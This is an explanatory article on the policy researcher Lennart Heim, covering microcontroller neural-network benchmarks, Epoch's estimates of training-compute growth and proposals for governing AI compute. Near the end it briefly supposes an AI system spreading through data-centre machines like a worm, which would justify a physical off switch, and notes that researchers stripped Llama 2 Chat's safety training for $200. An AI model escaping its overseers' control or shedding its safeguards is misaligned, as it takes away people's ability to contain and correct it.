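# Lennart Heim: from computer engineering to AI compute policy

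## Engineering training and the move into AI governance

Lennart Heim is an AI policy researcher who trained as a computer engineer and works on how to measure and govern the computing power behind AI. As of May 2026, Heim was working independently in Washington, DC, on semiconductors and AI policy, after leading the compute team at RAND, a US non-profit policy research organisation.

"Compute" is the field's word for that computing power. It covers the computation used to train or run an AI system, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. The term is used loosely, and Heim said in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the field had not settled on a real definition.

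A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Newspapers often confuse the two, which Heim complained about in the interview. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) compares the count to a distance, which does not tell you how long the journey takes because that depends on the vehicle. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a full day, or 86,400 seconds, performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

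Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim counts only the final training run, so the figure excludes earlier trial runs and understates how much compute the developer used. Compute governance uses rules about chips, data centres and cloud services to pursue AI policy goals. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute reading list* divides it into monitoring, restricting and promoting access to compute. Promoting access is easy to overlook because most of the public debate has been about restriction.

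### Education and early jobs

Heim studied at RWTH Aachen in Germany and ETH Zürich in Switzerland, according to *Lennart Heim*, a short biography on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD gives his subject as computer engineering; Heim has described it more exactly as electrical engineering with an emphasis on computer engineering. Neither the OECD's biography nor Heim's own gives degree titles, years of study or a thesis. The best dated evidence is from April 2021. *Measuring what Really Matters* (Heim, Biri and colleagues, 2021) lists Heim at both universities and acknowledges grants from the IDEA League, a network of European technical universities, and the German Academic Exchange Service. That would fit a research stay in Zürich by a student from Aachen, though the paper does not confirm it.

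Heim's list of earlier jobs includes research in neuroscience, work on embedded and wireless systems, measurements of unwanted radio emissions from 5G equipment, and a failed particulate-sensor start-up with friends. The list has no dates, and Heim says it is not in order.

### Neural networks on very small chips

In the 2021 paper, Heim and three engineers at ETH Zürich, Andreas Biri, Zhongnan Qu and Lothar Thiele, studied how to run neural networks on microcontrollers, a field known as TinyML. A microcontroller is a cheap, low-power computer on a single chip, found in devices such as thermostats and sensors. This is useful because microcontrollers are so common and because data that a device processes itself never has to leave it. Manufacturers sold 4.4 billion microcontrollers of one family, the ARM Cortex-M, in the last quarter of 2020 alone. But the chips are slow and have very little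 memory. One of the test boards took almost half a second for a single pass through LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, before the team had optimised anything.

Designers of networks for these chips usually compared candidates by counting operations, which they could do from a network's design before training it. But users notice delays and flat batteries, so Heim and colleagues wanted to know how well the operation count predicts a network's running time and energy use.

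So they measured two networks, LeNet and the much larger ResNet-20, on three Cortex-M boards (a very low-power one, a fast one and one in between). Timers in the software recorded how long each layer took. The chip also signalled the start and end of each layer through its output pins to an external meter, which logged the energy.

They tried two optimisations. The first, quantisation, stored each of the network's numbers in 8 bits. It cut LeNet's memory by 73%, from 320 to 85 kibibytes, while accuracy fell only from 98.79% to 98.74%. The second was CMSIS-NN, a library of routines written for the Cortex-M. On its own, the quantised network was no faster than the original running on a chip with dedicated circuitry for decimal arithmetic. Adding the library made it about four times faster. The fastest version of LeNet ran 13 to 16 times faster than the slowest, depending on the board. For ResNet-20,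 the speedup was 29 to 35 times on the two boards that could hold the unoptimised version.

This uneven speedup makes the operation count a less reliable guide to running time. ResNet-20 performs 141 times as many operations as LeNet. Before optimisation it took 123 to 127 times as long, so the count was a fair guide. After optimisation it took only 56 to 61 times as long, and an engineer who relied on the count would have overestimated the gap by a factor of more than two. The number of parameters, another popular measure, was a much worse guide, since ResNet-20 has only 3.4 times as many as LeNet.

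A Cortex-M handles 32 bits at a time, so it can load four 8-bit values at once if they line up in memory in groups of four. It can also apply one instruction to two values together. A layer gets the full benefit of both when its number of inputs is a multiple of four, but not when it has one input fewer. Heim and colleagues built test networks in which they changed one layer a step at a time, and found that adding a filter to the preceding layer could make the computation up to 7.7% faster, even though it required more operations.

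The type of layer mattered even more. The team calculated a time per operation for each type,

δ = t / c,

where t is the measured time and c the estimated number of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication plus one addition). Without the library, δ was 251 nanoseconds for an ordinary convolution, the standard layer in image networks, and 925 for a depthwise convolution, a variant that treats each input channel separately. The library made the ordinary kind 6.7 times faster but the depthwise kind only 2.2 times, because the depthwise layout in memory rules out loading values in groups. Dividing through gives roughly 37 and 415 nanoseconds. After optimisation, then, one depthwise operation took about eleven times as long as an ordinary one. That is awkward, since designers choose depthwise layers largely because they keep the operation count down.

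The energy a layer used was almost perfectly correlated with its running time, with a coefficient of 0.9995 across layers. The team had expected layers with many memory accesses to use energy out of proportion to their running time, because fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. They suspected that the two matched because memory access is also slow and so adds to the running time as well. On these chips, at least, running time is a good measure of energy use, while the operation count is a poor guide to energy, just as it is to speed. The relationship may not hold on larger processors, which can change their voltage or switch off parts of themselves.

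These results cover two networks, three boards and the software of early 2021, and the speedups are now of historical interest. Heim and colleagues granted that operation counts often work as a rough general-purpose proxy, and objected mainly to relying on them when the candidates are close. An error of a factor of two can ruin a choice between two sensor designs. Heim went on to use operation counts to compare AI training runs that differ by factors of thousands, where such an error does far less damage.

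### From hardware to governance

Heim's published work moved from microcontrollers to AI policy within about five months, but the interest seems older. According to an OECD biography, Heim had worked on threats from emerging technologies at think tanks and NGOs, which it does not name. Heim was also active in the Zürich group of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good.

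The fullest account of the change comes from the interview with Wiblin and Harris. Heim thought AI was a big deal but found technical safety work hard and could not see what a hardware engineer had to offer: "All I can do is build better AI chips. That seems bad." Heim dropped the matter for a while, but later came to think that compute was an important input to AI systems and that understanding it might help in understanding where AI was going. OpenAI had published a chart showing exponential growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Heim looked for people working on the implications, found almost none, and at first took this as a sign that the idea was poor.

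"Nobody" is a little strong, as Heim half conceded in the same conversation. Some people had looked into compute earlier, but they got stuck, or went into government and stopped publishing. Heim's 2021 series also draws on existing work, including reports on the chip supply chain from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and a list of research ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier. The field lacked someone with an engineering background who made compute their main subject. Heim has described much of that role as "translation work", which means asking engineers how the hardware behaves, working out the implications for governance, and explaining them to policymakers.

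### "Transformative AI and Compute"

Heim wrote the series during a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a programme on threats to humanity's survival, partly to test whether the subject was a good fit. The work took about 300 hours and was mentored by Ashwin Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant. Heim credited Andregg's thoughts on AI hardware with prompting a change of research interest. The summary appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 September 2021, and the longer parts followed. "Transformative AI" in the title means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

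The argument starts from the growth of training compute. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Heim and several collaborators gathered estimates for 57 systems and found a slower doubling time of 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. Heim was careful with this number because developers rarely disclosed their compute, so most entries were estimates, and the rule for including a system was vague. Posting on the forum as lennart, Heim told a commenter that the doubling time rose to about seven months with the outliers included, one or two of which were models built for efficiency. Such models often run on phones and embedded systems, which Heim had just been studying.

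Heim thought that more compute makes AI more capable, and judged compute at least as important to the past decade's progress as data or better algorithms, though he acknowledged that nobody had measured their relative contributions well. Part of the case came from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who had argued that general methods that can use more computation keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, however, found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier by a factor of 44. In a reply to a reader, Heim said that stronger evidence for algorithms as the main driver would be a reason to reconsider how far research budgets must shift towards compute.

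*Transformative AI and Compute* then turns to safety. Algorithms can be better or worse at following human intentions and datasets can be more or less biased, but compute varies only in quantity, and more of it tends to mean more capable and possibly more dangerous systems. Heim's best guess was therefore that compute could not itself make an AI system safe and could help only through decisions about who gets access to it. The interview does not explain why building better AI chips seemed bad, but a likely reason, given this argument, is that better chips increase the compute available to everybody.

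The third part of *Transformative AI and Compute*, from October 2021, draws on Anderljung and Carlier to give three reasons why governments could control access to compute. Large computing facilities take up physical space, often as much as a football field, which makes them easier to track than software. They use a lot of energy and cooling water. The supply chain for advanced chips also runs through a few firms. Heim added that a few cloud companies own much of the hardware. Heim also thought there was more agreement about the goal here, limiting access for less cautious actors, than about goals elsewhere in AI governance, although not about the policies that would achieve it. In a footnote, Heim predicted harsher limits on exports of AI hardware and suggested that governments might legally classify it as a weapon within the next decades.

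Heim pointed out a gap in the proposal in the first part. Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so anyone who steals the trained model escapes most of the control. Heim did not try to close the gap, and the governance part is short compared with the technical ones. Heim also expressed more confidence about hardware engineering than about what the trends meant for the future of AI, which seems appropriate for an engineer who had spent 300 hours on a new subject.

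*Transformative AI and Compute* ends with a long list of open questions, with stars on the ones Heim thought mattered most. The questions include how much of the growth in compute came from higher spending and how much from better chips, which new kinds of computing deserve watching, and whether AI could speed up the design of AI chips and thereby its own progress. Several unstarred questions seem closer to policy, such as whether someone could switch off hardware remotely or build in a self-destruct mechanism.

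Another starred question, about which measures of hardware performance are most informative, comes directly from the microcontroller work. Chip makers advertise a peak number of FLOP per second, but Heim warned that real workloads rarely reach it because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In practice, ten processors rated at 10 trillion FLOP per second each deliver less than 100 trillion combined. Heim wanted forecasters to base their trends on measured performance and proposed standard benchmarks for measuring it.

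Answering most of these questions required data that nobody had yet collected. The spreadsheet of training compute behind the series was already public and growing as a separate project, and Heim later co-founded Epoch, a research organisation that collects such data.

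## Epoch and the measurement of training compute

The spreadsheet led to a paper in February 2022, shortly before Heim and several collaborators founded Epoch. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 machine learning systems that appeared between 1952 and 2022. Jaime Sevilla, then at the University of Aberdeen, was the first author, and Heim's other co-authors were Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos. Heim had done part of the work during his 2021 Stanford fellowship.

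The team could not collect figures for every system since the 1950s, so it chose what it called milestone systems. A system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the state of the art. It also needed at least one mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable setting. Recent papers had had little time to gather citations, so the team relied on its own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards.

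### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so others have to estimate it. Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, explains how. It builds on two methods that OpenAI used in 2018.

One method counts operations from the model's design. Training repeats a cycle with two halves. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output, and each connection in the network costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust the network to reduce its error. This costs about twice as much, because for every layer the software must calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs for the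 layer before. Two operations forward and four backward make six. In a typical language model each parameter does this work once for every token, a word or piece of a word, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting any repeats.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives

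6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule breaks down when a model's parameter count doesn't reflect the number of operations it performs. An image network applies the same parameters at many positions in an image, so it performs far more operations than its parameter count suggests. Heim had already encountered this with ResNet-20 on microcontrollers. Some language models route each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so only the active ones count. Word embeddings, the tables in which a model looks up each token, contain parameters but require no arithmetic, which matters for small models. For the original Transformer of 2017, with about 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, the rule gives 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The layer-by-layer count in *Estimation*, Epoch AI's current description of its methods, gives a lower figure of 7.0 × 10^18, mostly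 because 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables.

The other method ignores the design and looks at the hardware:

C = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. OpenAI reported that training the large version of Image GPT, its model that generates pictures, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 30%, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP over 2,500 days. At the same utilisation, a training run of GPT-3's size would take the same chip about 97,000 days.

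Utilisation is hard to estimate. The guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but the reported figures it lists for large-scale training range from 25% for GPT-3 to as much as 62% for GSPMD, a method of spreading the work over many chips that Google used for its language model LaMDA. When Heim and his co-authors asked a few PhD students how much they had optimised their training runs, a typical answer was "I press the train button and wait". The peak speed is uncertain too, because chips run faster with less precise numbers and papers often omit the number format. Epoch AI now prefers to count operations wherever it has enough information.

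### The three eras

Sevilla and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each system's estimated training compute against its publication date. If a line rises by b powers of ten a year, compute doubles every 12 × log10(2) / b months. They found that compute grew slowly before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and quickly after it, and that a few very large models followed a separate trend.

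| Trend | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5× |
| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3× |

Until about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After that it grew much faster than chips improved. A trend of large-scale systems began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. These systems used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary milestone systems from the same time, and large companies paid for them. One rough estimate put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, at $35 million.

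The 5.7-month doubling time is longer than OpenAI's widely quoted 3.4 months. Over nearly the same years that OpenAI had studied, the larger dataset gave 3.7 months, so OpenAI's result holds up for its period. But that period included the point when a few companies jumped ahead of everyone else in training compute. Alex Lyzhov, who looked at 2018 to 2020, found a doubling time of more than two years, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Respectable estimates therefore ranged from a few months to over two years, depending largely on which years the analyst chose. This seems to me the best argument for a larger dataset.

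Heim (2023), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, discussed how the growth in training compute affected who could take part in AI research. Training compute had grown 55 million times in 12 years, equivalent to doubling every 5.6 months, while the fastest supercomputer had become only about 245 times faster. Higher spending had made up most of the difference, and since 2015 every model to set a record for training compute had come from industry. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), another summary of the same work, gives the growth since 2010 as 10 billion times, which probably compares a small early system with one of the largest late ones. Heim's figure describes the trend better.

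### How far to trust the data

The choice of start date for deep learning has little effect on the estimated doubling time of training compute. Many histories start the era in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier that beat its rivals by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, because by then researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips and speech recognition was turning to deep learning. Across all models, the doubling time is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. The doubling time for the earlier period changes a little more, from 21.3 months to 19.6 if that period is extended to the end of 2011.

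The evidence for a separate large-scale era is weaker. The team first picked out the unusually large models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced the selection. When it tried two lower cut-offs, the doubling time rose only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. This shows that the estimated growth rate depends little on the cut-off, but not that these models are really distinct from the rest. The team said that it was not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth might be noise.

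They also acknowledged that their choice of models favoured academic publications, papers in English, and large, recent systems. They thought the language bias made little difference. They argued that adding obscure papers evenly across the decades would lower the trend lines without changing their slopes, though obscure papers from the 1960s are harder to find than new ones. For recent years, they expected a broader sample to shorten the doubling time, since the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly than the others.

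Undisclosed training details are a more serious problem. The team compared different estimation methods on a few papers and concluded that most of its estimates were accurate to within a factor of about two. To allow for this, it recalculated the trends 1,000 times on resampled data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two. Yet Epoch AI notes that the team often assumed a utilisation of only 10% and often guessed the chip from the year of publication. If the true utilisation was 30%, the estimate is a third of the true value. Such an error has little effect on the estimated growth rate if it is about the same every year, but it makes individual estimates less reliable than the factor of two implies.

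The estimates may also contain mistakes. The team put its reasoning for each one in the spreadsheet so that others could check it, and reported that few people had suggested corrections. That is only mildly reassuring, since Epoch AI's guide contains an error in a worked example. The example squares the dimensions of the image where the guide's formula squares those of the filter, and so overstates the operations in one layer by a factor of 6,400.

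### Growth since 2022

The main growth rate in the 2022 paper has held up well. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* showed training compute for notable models growing by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. For frontier language models, the ones with the most training compute at any given time, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, showed growth by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and about a 10,000-fold increase over the period. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

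The slower growth of the largest models did not last. When Epoch AI examined the trend again in 2024, it found that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year for notable models, frontier models and the top models of leading companies. In his 2023 summary, Heim had called a six-month doubling time "probably unsustainable" because of the cost, but developers have sustained it so far.

Developers have increased training compute largely by buying more chips, which partly answers Heim's 2021 question about spending and hardware. Epoch AI attributes between 40% and 48% of the growth to the number of chips, depending on how many of the top models it includes. Training runs have also grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but this source of growth may run out. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit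 around 2027. They could still compensate by using even more chips.

Estimates for individual models have become less certain, even as the database has grown to more than 3,200 systems, because leading companies now disclose little about their largest models. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and a speculative figure may be out by a factor of 31 in either direction, which is more than two years of growth at the current pace. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For some models, Epoch infers compute from test scores, and it warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores. Errors of this size can have little effect on a trend across many models, but they matter much more when someone has to decide whether a particular model exceeds a legal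 compute threshold.

### Heim's role at Epoch

Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the organisation's founding to April 2022. Epoch has elsewhere given the year as 2021, when the collaboration on the dataset was already under way. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022), which Heim co-wrote, introduced the organisation to the public on 27 June 2022. The seven founding members were the six people who wrote the compute trends paper and Eduardo Infante-Roldán, a software engineer. Sevilla became director and Besiroglu associate director.

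Heim's title was strategy specialist. The version of *Announcing Epoch* on Epoch AI's own site describes the job as working out what Epoch's findings meant for strategy and policy and explaining this to people in AI governance. Heim also signed the 2023 summary as a research fellow at Epoch. In December 2025 Heim's own biography still said "strategy specialist", but by May 2026 Heim was using "co-founder" and describing the research role in the past tense. These descriptions are compatible, because Heim held the post of strategy specialist and was also a member of the founding team, who can fairly be called a co-founder. The date Heim left is less clear, but in April 2026 Epoch AI's team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, no longer listed Heim among the staff, board or advisers.

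Epoch was never Heim's main job. The early version of the announcement lists Heim's primary role as researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford. Epoch AI later changed the primary role to one at RAND.

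## GovAI and the case for governing compute

Heim was already a researcher at GovAI when Epoch introduced itself to the public in June 2022. While at GovAI, Heim turned from measuring compute to proposing rules for it. An undated OECD biography calls Heim a research affiliate at GovAI and a member of the OECD's Expert Group on Compute & Climate. By May 2024 Heim was a research fellow and led GovAI's work on compute governance, according to *Navigating the Complex Landscape of AI Compute Governance with Lennart Heim* (2024), an episode of the podcast AI, Government, and the Future. An undated biography at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also calls Heim a research fellow. GovAI's page on Heim gives the later title of adjunct fellow, but it still names RAND as Heim's employer, so it is poor evidence that the fellowship continues.

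### Why compute is easier to govern

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest version of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 February. They argued that governments can use compute to influence how companies develop AI. Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Heim, and Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge led the group of 19, which included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle. Five of the 19 worked at OpenAI, one of the few companies that rules on compute would cover. The group disagreed about which, if any, of its policy ideas were desirable, so these ideas are not necessarily Heim's recommendations.

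Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI system, along with people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues thought compute was the easiest of these to govern, partly because large amounts of it can be detected. Amazon, for example, had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would need over 25 megawatts even before cooling. Satellites can spot most data centers of that kind, though a determined government could put one underground, and satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing.

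Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, but anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable too, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. This concentration is probably the least permanent of the four properties because, as the group acknowledged, cutting a country off from chips gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

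Heim's 2021 argument had left a gap, because running a trained model takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues used this difference to argue for regulating training. A regulator can't find every computer that runs a copy of a model, and people who steal a model will ignore licensing rules. Someone could do great harm with even a single use, such as designing a pathogen. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips in one place for months.

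The group compared AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, since both are scarce, expensive equipment that inspectors can monitor. But it found no obvious nuclear parallel to a developer publishing a trained model's parameters for anyone to download. Downloading the parameters lets people skip the expensive step of training the model, whereas even people who know how a bomb works need enriched uranium to build one.

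### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues described twelve measures under three headings. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and with what resources. One visibility measure is an international registry to which manufacturers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced AI chip. Auditors could then notice when chips went missing. Each chip would need a unique identifier, but it was still unclear how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip.

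Allocation means changing who gets compute, or how fast. The boldest example is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices and release them gradually, much as some countries manage oil stocks. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest for at least six months. Unlike a production quota, this would preserve the incentive to build chip factories. But it would cost governments a great deal up front for chips that lose value every year, and it would give the reserve's managers power over the pace of AI development.

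For enforcement, manufacturers could limit how chips communicate. Chips within an approved set would exchange data at full speed, but their links to chips outside it would be too slow to train a large model efficiently. A buyer could then use the chips for ordinary work but could not assemble thousands of them into a supercomputer. The group called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative", and nobody had shown that it would withstand tampering.

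### Risks and proposed limits

Most of these measures give somebody more information or control, and the group devoted a long section to the risks. Records of computing work can reveal private activity or trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them from every leading company would be an obvious target for spies. The group thought control over compute was fairly widely spread. Centralising it could entrench an authoritarian government or let powerful companies use the regulator for their own ends.

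A mechanism for disabling chips remotely would be dangerous if hackers got hold of it. But in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim said that data centres should perhaps have a local version, "a big red off switch", in case an AI system spread through their machines like a computer worm.

As their main safeguard, Sastry and colleagues proposed leaving ordinary computing alone. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The US reporting rules of the time applied to training runs above 10^26 operations, and the group estimated that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. Their assumptions about chip speed and rental prices give about $520 million. The $100 million figure matches a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, their estimate for GPT-4. At either price, no university laboratory would come near the threshold.

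They also wanted governments to reserve these controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards, to review them at least once a year, and to let courts check how regulators used them. Privacy-preserving technology might let a regulator confirm that a company had complied without learning anything else.

Sastry and colleagues accepted that compute rules exempting small-scale computing would miss some dangerous cases, and that governments would need other policies for them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and a similar system might help someone design a biological weapon. Other researchers had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

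### Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies

By 2023, US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. To address this, Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim proposed adapting an idea from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). A know-your-customer scheme requires a business to check who its customers are and report certain ones to the government.

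Under the proposal, large companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, would verify the identity and ultimate owners of any customer whose compute exceeded a set amount. They would report "high-risk" customers to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce. Warning signs might include close ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than developers of current leading models had used. The government could then order the provider to cut a customer off.

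Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud, which they thought would drive customers to other suppliers and weaken the US industry. They also saw an advantage in renting chips over exporting them, because a provider can stop a rental at any time, while a chip that has left the country can no longer be controlled. Providers also bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the number of operations a customer has run from the bill, without looking at any code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold.

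The banking precedent is only partly encouraging. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers also learned to split large payments into amounts just below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several providers. The providers could catch this by comparing records, but competition law may restrict what rivals can share.

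*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by proposing that cloud providers, besides keeping records, secure their customers' models against theft, verify what customers told regulators, and in some cases deny service to those who broke the rules. Providers would estimate a customer's maximum compute from the hardware, much as Epoch does for training runs, and also track how fast the customer was computing. A customer who trained part of a model with one provider and then moved to another might stay below the limit on total operations at each, but the providers could still detect the high speed. They could not see details such as the training data unless the customer shared them or new hardware could verify them confidentially.

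President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already adopted part of such a scheme. It directed the Commerce Department to make US providers report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the requirement to American customers, since an American company could also build a dangerous model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

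The US government has since addressed the rental gap by restricting chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Egan and Heim proposed monitoring customers and leaving most rentals unrestricted, whereas this rule makes a data centre's access to chips depend on whom it serves. Both address remote access, but that is not evidence that Heim influenced the rule. Members of Congress had introduced a bill against Chinese cloud access in July 2023, three months before the paper, and Microsoft had also called for know-your-customer checks by then.

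### Compute thresholds as a first filter

The 10^26 figure in Biden's order is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra legal duties. The order required developers of models above it to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share safety test results. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

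In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and his GovAI colleague Leonie Koessler defended this use of compute but called it a very crude measure of risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, a lower error tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous. These relationships are imprecise, and the last also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

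Testing a model's abilities would track risk better than measuring its training compute, but the tests have to wait until the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, using the planned design and data. The estimate takes little effort, and a cloud provider can check it from outside. Training compute is also harder to game than a test score, because a developer who cuts compute without improving the algorithms gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler therefore proposed using a compute threshold to pick out the few models that deserve attention, then testing those models to determine which safeguards they need.

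Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that fixed compute thresholds were a mistake because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". For example, a model can become much more capable by using more compute on each answer, which does not add to its training total.

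Heim and Koessler agreed that compute was a crude proxy and might become a worse one, but they argued that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds were for and how existing laws used them. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, so exceeding the threshold leads to further assessment but doesn't decide the outcome. This is a good answer for harmless models that the threshold catches by mistake, but a weaker one for dangerous models below it, which may never be assessed. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds, such as their number of users.

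Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only the compute used in pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the approach in the AI Act's preamble, which includes later training in the total, now looks better.

The American threshold ended when Biden's order was revoked. The EU's has had legal force since August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and it may need to. As of July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU above 10^25, though a handful of others probably exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.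 A threshold that so many models exceed would no longer single out the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler had foreseen this reason to raise the threshold. They had also foreseen a reason to lower it, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. They did not think anyone could say in advance which way the number should move.

### What happens when training gets cheaper

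Falling training costs are a problem for every proposal in this section. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Konstantin Pilz was at Georgetown University and Nicholas Brown at RAND.

They separated two causes. If a developer invests i dollars, the price and speed of chips determine how many operations b the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance p that those operations produce:

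b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve with time. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the number needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months. Over four years, the first trend cuts costs by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of about 40. Together they cut costs by a factor of roughly 160, close to the 200-fold fall in the example.

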